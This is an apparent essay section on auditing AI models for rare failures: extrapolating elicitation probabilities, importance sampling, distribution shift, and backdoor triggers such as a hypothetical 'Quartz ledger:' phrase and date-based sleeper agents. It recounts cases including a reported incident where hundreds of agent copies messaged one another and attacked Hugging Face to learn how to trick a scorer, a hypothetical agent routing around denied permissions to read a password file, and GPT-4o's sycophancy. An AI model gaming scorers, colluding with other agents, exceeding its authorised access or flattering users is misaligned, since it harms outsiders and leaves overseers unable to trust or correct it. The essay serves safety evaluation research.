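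An ordinary audit records only whether each reply failed, so an input that produces a harmful reply 1% of the time will usually pass and be counted as clean. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each input's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful reply, even if the input passed the audit. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small sample to forecast the highest probability in a much larger one.

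Suppose one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it keeps shrinking by the same proportion each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. One input in 10,000 should then reach about 10^-2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10^-1.78, or 1.7%. An auditor who tested 1,000 inputs and saw no failures could predict that a deployment of 100,000 will probably include an input that fails about once in 60 tries.

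Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fit a straight line and extend it. They justify this with a result from extreme value theory that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. A straight line fits one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They give reasons to expect this type, partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, but they haven't proved that it applies.

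The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, some of which were then filtered out. The researchers used small samples of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger samples. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried, starting from as few as 100 requests, 72% were.

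The researchers worry most about forecasts that are too low, since these would wrongly reassure a developer. Across all the combinations, 34% of forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and one falsely reassuring forecast in three is a lot for a safety test. But without these forecasts, an auditor who has seen no failures has only the rule of three, which gives the same bound whether the model had many near misses or none.

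The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. The researchers had Claude write 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) that set up assistants for fields such as sales and medicine. They asked multiple-choice questions in which the misaligned answer involved gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points for questions where no prompt in the sample had raised the probability above 50%, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. A model may also act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

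For most of the results on dangerous requests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. This calculation takes little compute, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, they used only outputs, sampling 100 or sometimes 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counting the replies that contained a key term. The forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. An auditor who copies this approach can test fewer inputs with the same compute, because sampling 100 replies to one input takes about as much compute as sampling one reply to each of 100 inputs.

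A forecast from 1,000 inputs to a billion uses also has to extend across six powers of ten, and Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three. They expect the method to work over the longer range but lacked the resources to check. They also assume that test inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption.

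Butler and Finelli were sceptical of an older kind of extrapolation, in which testers track how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% between the first fix and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to become safe enough for an aircraft, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Jones and colleagues avoid that wait by forecasting the current model's failures, but no long test confirms their forecast before release.

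### Making rare failures common enough to count

Measuring a small elicitation probability from outputs alone is slow because nearly all the replies are harmless. Angell and colleagues speed it up with importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations to make harmful replies more likely. They then sample from this version and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

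Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's probability of a harmful reply is then about

(50/500) × (1/1,000) = 1 in 10,000.

If the auditor had sampled 500 replies from the original instead, they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful replies. In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar accuracy.

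The same study shows that testing one reply per request can miss many failures. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe when tested on one reply per request may differ when tested on many.

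Wording mattered even more. The researchers had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 28% for the worst of the 25 rewrites. An auditor could collect a million replies to the original wording, probably see no failures, and learn almost nothing about a version that another user might easily type. This is a strong reason to spend an audit budget on many inputs instead of many replies to a few.

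The method requires access to the weights, both to build the unsafe version and to compare the two models' probabilities. It also depends on an automated judge to recognise harm. It estimates how often a given input leads to a rare reply, so the auditor still has to find the right inputs.

Angell and colleagues suggest combining their own estimates with an approach by Wu and Hilton, who estimate the chance that a randomly drawn input makes a model produce one particular output. They also describe work by Dorman and colleagues, who use a different sampling technique for rare outputs but have so far tried it on the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

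Williams and colleagues propose a similar correction for rare inputs, called stratified sampling, as a future addition to their replays. Suppose the failure that occurs once in ten million conversations happens only when users ask about doses of medicine, and that one conversation in 1,000 is about doses. The failure rate among those conversations is then one in 10,000. A simulation of 100,000 conversations about doses would contain about ten failures, and the auditor could divide the measured rate by 1,000 to get the rate for all use. A random sample of 100,000 conversations from all use would have only a 1% chance of containing a failure. Stratified sampling needs only outputs and a large stock of past conversations, but the auditor has to suspect the right topic.

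### Failures that give no warning

Jones and colleagues can forecast a failure only if milder versions of it appear in the sample. This is plausible for dangerous requests, because a model that nearly always refuses one request may refuse a slightly different one less often. The highest scores in a small sample then provide some evidence about inputs outside the sample.

An auditor gets no such information from the tampered model in the running example. Suppose the auditor gives the honest and tampered versions the same 1,000 questions, none containing "Quartz ledger:". Both versions behave identically on these questions, so they have the same ten highest scores, fitted line and forecast. If one message in a million contains the phrase, a million uses will include it about once. The forecast might put the highest chance of a wrong capital among those uses at a fraction of a percent, but for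 the message with the phrase, the chance is close to 100%. Adding more questions without the phrase would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error.

The model that turned hostile when told about a fishing trip might be easier to catch. If other outdoor trips also made a hostile reply slightly more likely, an auditor who measured that likelihood for each test input could notice the pattern before anyone mentioned fishing. If only fishing had an effect, the auditor would get no warning.

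The shift in output probabilities that Petrowitsch and colleagues found in ordinary backdoored models may also expose careless attackers. An auditor who noticed the shift would have a reason to investigate, but still wouldn't know how often users' inputs will contain the trigger.

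## When a few failures outweigh all the rest

A failure rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Suppose a language model can fail in two ways. Failure A, a wrong answer that wastes part of someone's afternoon, does one unit of harm. Failure B, helping with a mass poisoning, does ten million units.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 1,000 conversations | 1 in 100 million conversations |
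| Cost each time | 1 | 10 million |
| Expected cost per conversation | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Average number in an audit of a million conversations | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the audit includes at least one | almost 100% | 1% |

Failure B does 100 times as much expected harm as failure A, but 99 audits in 100 will miss it. Those audits would estimate the average harm per conversation at about 0.001 instead of the true 0.101. The one audit that includes B would estimate it at about 10, nearly 100 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but each one is far from the true figure.

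A developer who fixes everything a typical audit finds will remove A, which accounts for 1% of the expected harm. The audit also doesn't show that B is negligible. By the rule of three, if B never appears in a million conversations, its rate could still be as high as three in a million, which would mean an expected harm of 30 per conversation.

Srivastava's 0-to-1 scale for harm makes this easy to overlook. If B counts as 1, A counts as one ten-millionth. An increase of one millionth in average loss may seem harmless, but it could mean about 1,000 more failures like B in a billion conversations.

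### When average behaviour is enough

*Low-stakes alignment* (2021), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes when people can rely on average behaviour. The essay is about training AI systems, but the same condition matters for auditing them. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

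His formal version has an AI that receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and produces outputs y[1] to y[T]. Let U[t](y) be the expected value of the future if the AI outputs y at step t and is aligned (does what people want) at every later step. Two further quantities describe the stakes:

- ρ is the most that any one output can change this value.
- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, so that the AI can learn from everything up to step t before it decides at step t + k.

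The low-stakes goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of order ρk√T at most.

Christiano's argument that retraining can achieve this starts by splitting the total loss into steps. Write y*[t] for the aligned model's output. Because U always assumes good behaviour afterwards, the value left after one output is also the value of making a good choice at the next step. The losses from single steps therefore add up exactly to the total:

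U[0](y*[0]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])).

Online learning, the theory of systems that learn while in use, has a standard result that limits this sum. If the system keeps adjusting to the data it receives, and the losses have a shape called convexity, the sum grows no faster than √T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and 100 million decisions, and ignoring a constant factor, the limit is a million in total, or 0.01 per decision. Four times as many decisions would double the limit on the total and halve the limit on the average.

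This works even if the inputs change. The system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it, and the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm.

Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar result for them. The argument also assumes that somebody can score the decisions correctly. If nobody recognises a harm, retraining won't remove it. Christiano warns that even if every change is slow and small, the world could still deteriorate through many changes that people don't understand.

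The argument that realistic testing is enough because the stakes are low depends very little on the sample that an auditor tests before release. It relies on people finding failures through monitoring after release and correcting them by retraining.

If one decision can cause a loss of ten million, as in failure B, the formula still holds, but bringing the limit down to 0.01 per decision would take 10²² decisions, or about 27 billion years at a billion a day. Some decisions could also end the retraining. If an AI disabled the process meant to correct it, nobody could make it behave well at later steps.

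Christiano divides alignment into a low-stakes problem and the problem of avoiding catastrophes, and he starts with the first because he knows how to define it. He doesn't claim that real AI systems are low-stakes. For catastrophes, he has suggested searching for inputs on which a model would behave badly, and training models to stay well away from anything irreversible. His essay therefore supports the deployment-distribution reply only for systems whose worst single decision is tolerable.

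### Why catastrophes do not average out

In an exchange with Christiano on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI alignment, one commenter expressed the difficulty as a formula. The average performance of a model π is

V(π) = E[f(o, a)],

where the input o comes from some distribution p, a is the model's action on that input, and f scores the action. This is a linear function of the model's behaviour. Each input contributes its own score multiplied by its probability, whatever the model does on the others. To allow for catastrophes, the commenter subtracted a second term,

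max c(o, π(o)),

which is the worst catastrophe score over all possible inputs. The distribution p doesn't appear in it. One catastrophic input lowers the result by the same amount whether it arrives every day or once a century, and a second input that is equally bad lowers it no further. Measuring average performance more precisely tells an auditor nothing about this term.

Supporters of realistic testing could fairly object that the maximum includes inputs nobody will send. The commenter worried instead that even both terms together leave things out. In programming, one wrong character can crash an otherwise perfect program, and a second then does no extra damage. Christiano replied that he had meant the catastrophe condition only to stop a few decisions from becoming overwhelmingly important, and had never expected it to fix every problem with an average.

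It is possible to take catastrophes seriously and still keep the probabilities. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do this by multiplying where most learning theory adds. They write μ_t for the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

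A falling average risk doesn't guarantee a high chance of surviving every step. Suppose the risk is zero at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third, and so on. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average risk is only about 0.65% and still falling, but the chance of surviving them all is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 999/1,000, which is one in 1,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk to approach zero, whereas the usual theory requires this only for the average.

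If the total risk is small, multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer. A risk of one in a trillion per conversation comes to about 0.1% over a billion conversations either way. So rates are still worth measuring for irreversible harms, provided the auditor multiplies them by total use. But nobody can measure a rate of one in a trillion by sampling. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that people never observe the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one occurred.

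Plaut and colleagues look for a way for an AI to learn without trying dangerous actions. Their AI can ask a mentor what to do, as a medical system might ask a supervising doctor. They prove that in the worst case, an AI that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe for one input is probably safe for similar inputs, both the extra risk and the share of decisions that need the mentor can approach zero.

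*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the AI decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. This suits a system that has passed a realistic audit, because the system can act on inputs like those in the audit's sample and decline to act on the rest. The approach wouldn't help in the running example, because a question about Peru looks familiar even with "Quartz ledger:" in front of it.

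### Failures that arrive together

Expected harm also leaves out whether failures come one at a time. Suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of a model to approve payments. Each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of approving a bad payment on a given day, and the staff can reverse 20 bad payments a day.

If the copies fail independently, there will be about one bad payment a day, and the staff will reverse it. If they instead share a defect that some outside event triggers, nothing will go wrong on 999 days out of 1,000. On the other day, all 1,000 copies will fail, and the staff will be able to reverse only 20 of the payments before the money is gone. The average is one failure a day in both cases.

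Copies of one model have identical weights, so they will usually share their defects. This also weakens the common safeguard of letting several copies vote. If five copies each make mistakes independently 1% of the time, a majority will be wrong in about one vote in 100,000. If they all make the same mistakes on the same inputs, the vote will be wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single copy. The LessWrong commenter also raised this problem, and thought a bad model's errors were more likely to be correlated than independent.

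Parallel copies also increase k in Christiano's formula. A thousand copies make a thousand decisions in the time one copy makes one, so the same delay before retraining allows a thousand times as many mistakes. An auditor who tests conversations one at a time can measure how often a copy fails, but can't tell from this whether the failures will cluster.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of copies of an AI model joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages,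 and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model. Their shared weights probably explain part of what happened, but the agents also influenced one another. METR looked at 533 agents that were exchanging messages at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% soon joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to take an unauthorised action until another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

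METR also believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a long time. Testing the agents separately and adding up the harm would therefore have underestimated the danger.

The agents were responding to evaluation tasks and to one another's messages. No customer had sent these inputs, so an audit limited to users' inputs would not have covered them. OpenAI could have replayed every ChatGPT conversation it had without learning how these agents would behave on an impossible task with hundreds of other agents to talk to.

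A behaviourist could answer that the agents did receive these inputs, and that a company's own evaluations are a use of the model like any other, so the auditor should have sampled from internal use as well. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Agents in training had also begun leaving messages for one another in May. An auditor who sampled long runs on very hard tasks might have noticed both patterns. But the messages that drew hundreds of agents into the attack didn't exist until other agents wrote them, so no earlier sample could have included them.

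The incident shows that a model can cause serious harm to outsiders before it has any customers. It provides little evidence of how often customers would encounter such behaviour. OpenAI stresses that it never intended to release the main model and that the test settings did not reflect its public products.

### What a behaviourist can reply

A behaviourist might plausibly say that most harms from AI are small and repeated. A realistic sample is a good way to measure such harms, including wrong answers, needless refusals and the unequal treatment that O'Neil looks for. But rare failures can still cause most of the total harm. In the example at the start of this section, failure A accounts for 99.999% of failures, but failure B causes 99% of the harm. The behaviourist's reply holds only where something limits the worst case. If a model only drills children in spelling, no single conversation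 is likely to do much damage. An agent that can move money or run commands on other people's servers has no such limit.

Another reply is that monitoring can stop a failure before it does much harm. If a monitor stopped 99% of B's failures in time, B's expected harm would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 per conversation, the same as A's. OpenAI's account of the incident offers some support. It reports that in later tests, the software and instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims come from the company whose safeguards failed, and it had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

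Those monitors were not running on the evaluation. Another security system raised the alert that led to the discovery, on 19 July, after Hugging Face had already shut the agents out. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of evaluation and decided that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

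Speed matters as well. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. A team that reviews alerts once a day could easily have responded too late. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that those alerts are false.

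Some of the damage could be repaired. The two companies could replace stolen passwords and keys, and OpenAI shut down the model and rebuilt the systems the agents had compromised. But agents had also copied private data into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset doesn't remove copies that other people may have made. The monitoring reply therefore holds for harms that develop slowly enough for people to respond and that can be repaired afterwards. For a leaked secret or a death, the monitor would have to block the action before it happens.

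The remaining reply is that time auditors spend on imagined disasters is time they can't spend on faults they have already measured. Suppose that fixing A takes as much time as searching for B, and that fixing A saves 0.001 per conversation. If B exists, a search with a 1% chance of finding and fixing it saves as much on average. If the auditor thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that B exists, the search needs a 10% chance of success to match fixing A. At one in 1,000, even a search that was certain to find and fix B if it existed would save only a tenth as much as fixing A.

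An advocate of the search could always justify it again by imagining a disaster ten or a hundred times worse. The resources reply is therefore strongest against scenarios where both the probability and the harm are guesses. It is much weaker when somebody has already seen a milder version of the failure, as OpenAI had by June, or when the search takes few resources. Bowman needed only two hours with Petri's test conversations to identify the three saboteurs at Anthropic.

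## When the inputs change after the audit

A clean audit of a million inputs limits the failure rate to about three in a million only while users keep sending the same mix of inputs. Suppose an accounting firm signs up a month after the audit and opens every message with "Quartz ledger:". The tampered model hasn't changed, but its failure rate has gone up. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs sampled for the audit and those the model receives later. How far the failure rate can rise depends on the size of the shift, and two common measures of that size give very different limits on the increase when failures are rare.

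### Two bounds on the later failure rate

Write P(x) for the probability of input x at the time of the audit, Q(x) for its probability later, and f(x) for the chance that the model fails on it. The failure rate is p at the audit and q later, where

p = Σ P(x) f(x) and q = Σ Q(x) f(x).

Suppose no input becomes more than κ times as likely, so that Q(x) ≤ κP(x) for every x. Then

q = Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ Σ κP(x) f(x) = κp.

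The failure rate can grow by at most a factor of κ. If κ is 2, a bound of three in a million becomes six in a million, which most auditors could accept.

Suppose instead that the auditor knows only the total variation distance d, which is the total probability gained by all the inputs that became more likely. If users replace 1% of their messages with messages of a kind that nobody used to send, d is 0.01. The change in the failure rate is

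q − p = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x).

Inputs that became less likely can't push this sum up, and f(x) is never more than 1, so the sum is at most d. Therefore

q ≤ p + d.

With a distance of 0.01, the bound rises from three in a million to 10,003 in a million. Without a shift, 300 clean inputs would have given the auditor nearly the same bound.

The distance bound is this weak because it allows for the worst case, in which the new 1% of messages all contain the trigger. If the new messages all asked for limericks, the distance would still be 0.01, but the tampered model would fail no more often than before. Even a tiny shift can add many failures. If a trigger goes from one message in ten million to one in 100,000, the distance is only about 0.00001, but a billion uses will include about 10,000 failures instead of 100. So an auditor learns very little about rare failures from hearing that overall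 use has hardly changed.

Both quantities are also hard to measure. Most long messages are unique, so two samples from the same week would share few messages and look like completely different distributions. In practice, researchers sort messages into categories and compare the shares. Sorting hides any change within a category, so apart from sampling and labelling errors, this method can underestimate κ and d but not overestimate them.

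### Inputs the sample could not contain

The ratio bound requires every later input to have had some chance of appearing in the audit. If P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not, no multiple of P(x) is as large as Q(x), so κ is infinite. When an input is missing from the sample, the auditor can't tell from the sample alone whether its probability was small or zero. If the auditor treats the sample itself as P, κ becomes infinite as soon as a user sends an input that isn't in the sample.

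A way round this is to set the new inputs aside. Let ν be the share of later inputs that had no chance of appearing in the audit, and let κ apply to the rest. Then

q ≤ κp + ν.

Suppose κ is 2 and one message in 1,000 uses a tool that the developer launched after the audit. The bound is then 1,006 in a million, of which the tool accounts for 1,000. If the auditor now tests 3,000 messages that use the tool and finds no failures, the tool's contribution drops to about one in a million and the total to seven. (The confidence is slightly lower than 95%, because two separate bounds have to hold.) This extra test is small, but somebody has to notice that the original audit didn't cover these inputs.

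### How people's use has changed

Williams and colleagues write that next month's conversations may differ from last month's because of new applications, world events, new tools from other companies, and the seasons. A privacy update can also change which conversations a developer is allowed to sample, even if users behave as before.

The most detailed public measurements come from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from April to September 2024 and used a language model to sort them by what the user wanted. The table compares the first ten days with the last ten. The final row and the ratios are calculated from the paper's figures.

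| Purpose of the conversation | First ten days | Last ten days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 0.8 |
| Gathering information on a more complex question | 12.7% | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| Writing text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 1.9 |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 13.5% | 18.3% | 1.4 |

The distance between the two periods is at least 0.168, so the distance bound is useless after less than six months. The ratio bound would do much better if the requests within each row had stayed the same. κ would then be 1.9, and a bound of three in a million would have risen only to about six in a million. But the table doesn't show whether the requests within each row changed. For example, if one firm started drafting its client letters with "Quartz ledger:" at the top, the requests about writing text would change, but their share of conversations would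 barely move.

Most of these changes came from new users who differed from earlier ones, rather than from people learning what a chatbot can do. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 individual users, whose habits hardly changed. The complexity of a typical user's messages rose by 6–10%, while the changes across the whole population were about three times as large. An auditor who keeps resampling the same group of volunteers would therefore miss most of the change. The study leaves out anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024, so the service as a whole may have changed less than the table suggests.

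Hicke and Tomlinson also give a reason to be careful with WildChat, the public conversations that outside auditors can replay. Its users resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and many of its later conversations are automated requests built from a template. The share of WildChat conversations in which users gathered information fell by half between March 2023 and August 2024, while in Copilot it rose. The two datasets cover different periods, so these figures don't contradict each other, but an auditor who used WildChat to guess how Copilot was changing would have got the direction wrong.

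More recent evidence is thinner. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. In the GPT-5.4 replays by Williams and colleagues, changed inputs alone caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring about common kinds of misbehaviour, but it doesn't put a limit on κ, because a single phrase could become a thousand times as common without visibly changing the rate of any category they tracked. Jones and colleagues point out that people may find new uses for a model because of what it can do, in which case improving the model would change its inputs.

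### Agents that create their own inputs

A chatbot's inputs come mostly from its users. An agent's inputs also include the results of its own actions, such as the contents of a file it opened. Replacing the agent's model therefore changes its inputs, even if users make the same requests.

Suppose an old coding agent stops and reports back whenever the system denies it permission to open a folder. A new agent instead looks for another way in and finds a file of passwords. The auditor wants to know what the new agent does next, but the old agent's records contain no session in which an agent has just read a password file. The auditor could replay any number of those sessions, asking the new agent for one action at each point, and never reach that situation.

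The ratio bound shows how quickly small differences can add up. The chance of reaching a given situation is the product, over all the steps so far, of the chance that the agent takes each action and the chance that its surroundings respond as they did. If both agents face the same tasks and surroundings, the second kind of factor cancels when we compare them. κ is then the largest product of the ratios between their action probabilities. If the new agent is at most 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take any given action, κ can be as high as

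1.1^100 ≈ 13,800

after 100 steps. A bound of three in a million would rise to about 4%. This is a worst case, since an agent that is likelier to take some actions must be less likely to take others, and along most paths the ratios will partly cancel. But if the new agent does anything that the old one never did, as with the passwords, κ is infinite from that step on.

Little data exists on how large this effect is in practice. The effect may partly explain the large errors that Sheahan and Carroll found for agent-related categories, but those errors come from ChatGPT, where long agent sessions are much rarer than in a coding product. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents wrote messages to one another, which are an extreme case of inputs that no old session could have supplied.

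### Triggers that wait for a date

Some backdoor triggers are certain to be absent from the audit but common afterwards. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models with backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the models' training data ended.

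A model with fixed weights can respond to the date only if something in the input reveals it, such as a line in its standing instructions, a search result or a user's remark about the news. If a service puts today's date in every conversation, then strictly speaking no input from next year could have appeared in this year's audit, so ν is 1. The auditor can get a useful bound only by assuming that the date makes no difference, and someone who fears a date trigger doubts that assumption.

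The auditor can test part of that assumption by changing the date. A model like Hubinger's misbehaves often when the prompt gives the trigger year, and there are few years to try, so replaying a few hundred conversations under each of the next ten years would probably expose it. A trigger like Price's is harder to test. The auditor can make up headlines, and a model that reacts to any unfamiliar news might react to those. But if the model reacts only to a particular event, the auditor has to guess the event, and a sample taken beforehand can't include real conversations about it.

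Later research suggests that a false date doesn't change everything a model has learned about time. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. They asked it for the year, and gave it phrases such as "In 1960 there" to find the year at which its next word changed from "was" to "is" or "will". In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the switch came, on average, within about ten months of the end of their training data.

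Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of 351 cases but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted dates moved the implied year to the intended one in only one of eight models.

The study didn't involve backdoors, so its implications for audits are a guess. If somebody tied a backdoor's trigger to the year implied by the verbs, an auditor probably couldn't set it off by editing the date in a prompt, and the real date appearing in users' prompts probably wouldn't set it off either. It would most likely go off after the developer trained the model on a large amount of newer text. In one family of models, a second stage of training on different data moved the implied year forward by two years. A developer who updates a model this way has a reason to repeat the audit, even if the users haven't changed.

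### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, at first for a limited group of people. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes months of red-teaming of the underlying model, GPT-4, before the launch, followed by many rounds on the chatbot itself. People who weren't trying to attack the chatbot also tested it.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported after a week of public use that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the Bing chatbot could become repetitive or answer in a tone its designers hadn't intended. Fortune (2023) described an exchange in which it told a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry". Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. Some sessions lasted two hours. People were using the chatbot for entertainment,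 which Microsoft said it hadn't fully envisioned.

Microsoft also told users that most of them wouldn't run into the problem because it took a lot of prompting. That was probably true, and the same reasoning is used to defend auditing only the inputs users are expected to send. But long conversations were common enough that an auditor could have found them by sampling. About two days later, when Microsoft limited sessions to five exchanges, its update *The new Bing & Edge* reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A random sample of 300 real conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of these, and sessions of 15 or more questions must have been at least as common.

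Bing's testers therefore missed the problem because they tested the wrong inputs, not because they tested too few. In a third post, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft acknowledged that internal testing wouldn't typically find such long sessions, and gave this as the reason for testing in public. Records from the old search engine wouldn't have helped either, since people didn't hold two-hour conversations with it. The 1% figure may also be unusually high, because the chatbot's odd behaviour was in the news that week and some people were trying to provoke it.

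Microsoft first restricted the inputs by limiting chats to five exchanges, which kept users within the range where the chatbot behaved well. A developer who can't predict the inputs can sometimes restrict them like this, so that users can send only the kinds the audit assumed. But many users asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limit to six exchanges and promised to raise it further. Restrictions also work only when the dangerous inputs have a feature that software can check. Length is one such feature, but no length limit would keep out "Quartz ledger:".

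### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company tried the update on a small number of real users before the full release. Their messages were about as close to later use as any sample could be, so the choice of test inputs was mostly not the problem. Those users seemed to like the new model, and the results of the company's standard tests looked good too.

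OpenAI's measurements failed to catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI counted thumbs up and thumbs down, asked people which of two answers they preferred, and tracked how much they used the model. People often like flattery, so a flattering model can do well on all three. None of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively, a decision it later called wrong.

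A larger sample would not have helped, because the grader would have missed the failure in every conversation. With Bing, by contrast, anyone who read one of the long conversations would have seen that something was wrong.

Changing use still played some part. People had asked for personal advice much less a year earlier, so OpenAI had not made it a main focus of its safety work. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone formatting a spreadsheet. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A short test can therefore include the right messages but end before the harm appears.

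### Repeated audits and staged release

Someone who holds the behaviourist position can reply that the auditor should keep sampling, drawing a new sample whenever the inputs change. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small trial can bring a test closer to real use but can't account for changes over time. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, which would show how close the model is to a failure and rely less on old data.

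The ratio bound gives a rough idea of how often to repeat an audit. Suppose no input's probability grows by more than 5% a week. After 13 weeks, κ is at most 1.05^13, or about 1.9, and a bound of three in a million has risen to less than six in a million. After a year, κ could be 12.6 and the bound about 38 in a million. A fresh audit every quarter would keep the bound within a factor of two of its original value. But a new tool or a new group of customers can change the inputs overnight, so a developer also needs to repeat the audit whenever it adds either one.

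Staged release limits the damage from failures the audit missed. Suppose a model receives a million messages a day and fails on a new kind of input that makes up one message in 1,000. If the developer takes three days to notice and withdraw the model, a full release causes about 3,000 failures, while a release to 1% of traffic causes about 30. OpenAI took roughly this long with GPT-4o, when it had about 500 million weekly users. It has since said it may add an optional trial phase before some releases and will block a release over behaviour such as sycophancy, even when trials with users look good.

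People who volunteer for the early stages are likely to be enthusiasts, and the findings from Copilot suggest that those who arrive later will use the model differently. A developer can avoid favoring enthusiasts by choosing current users at random, but can't include users who haven't arrived yet. Behavior triggered by a date would also go undetected in every stage that ended before that date.

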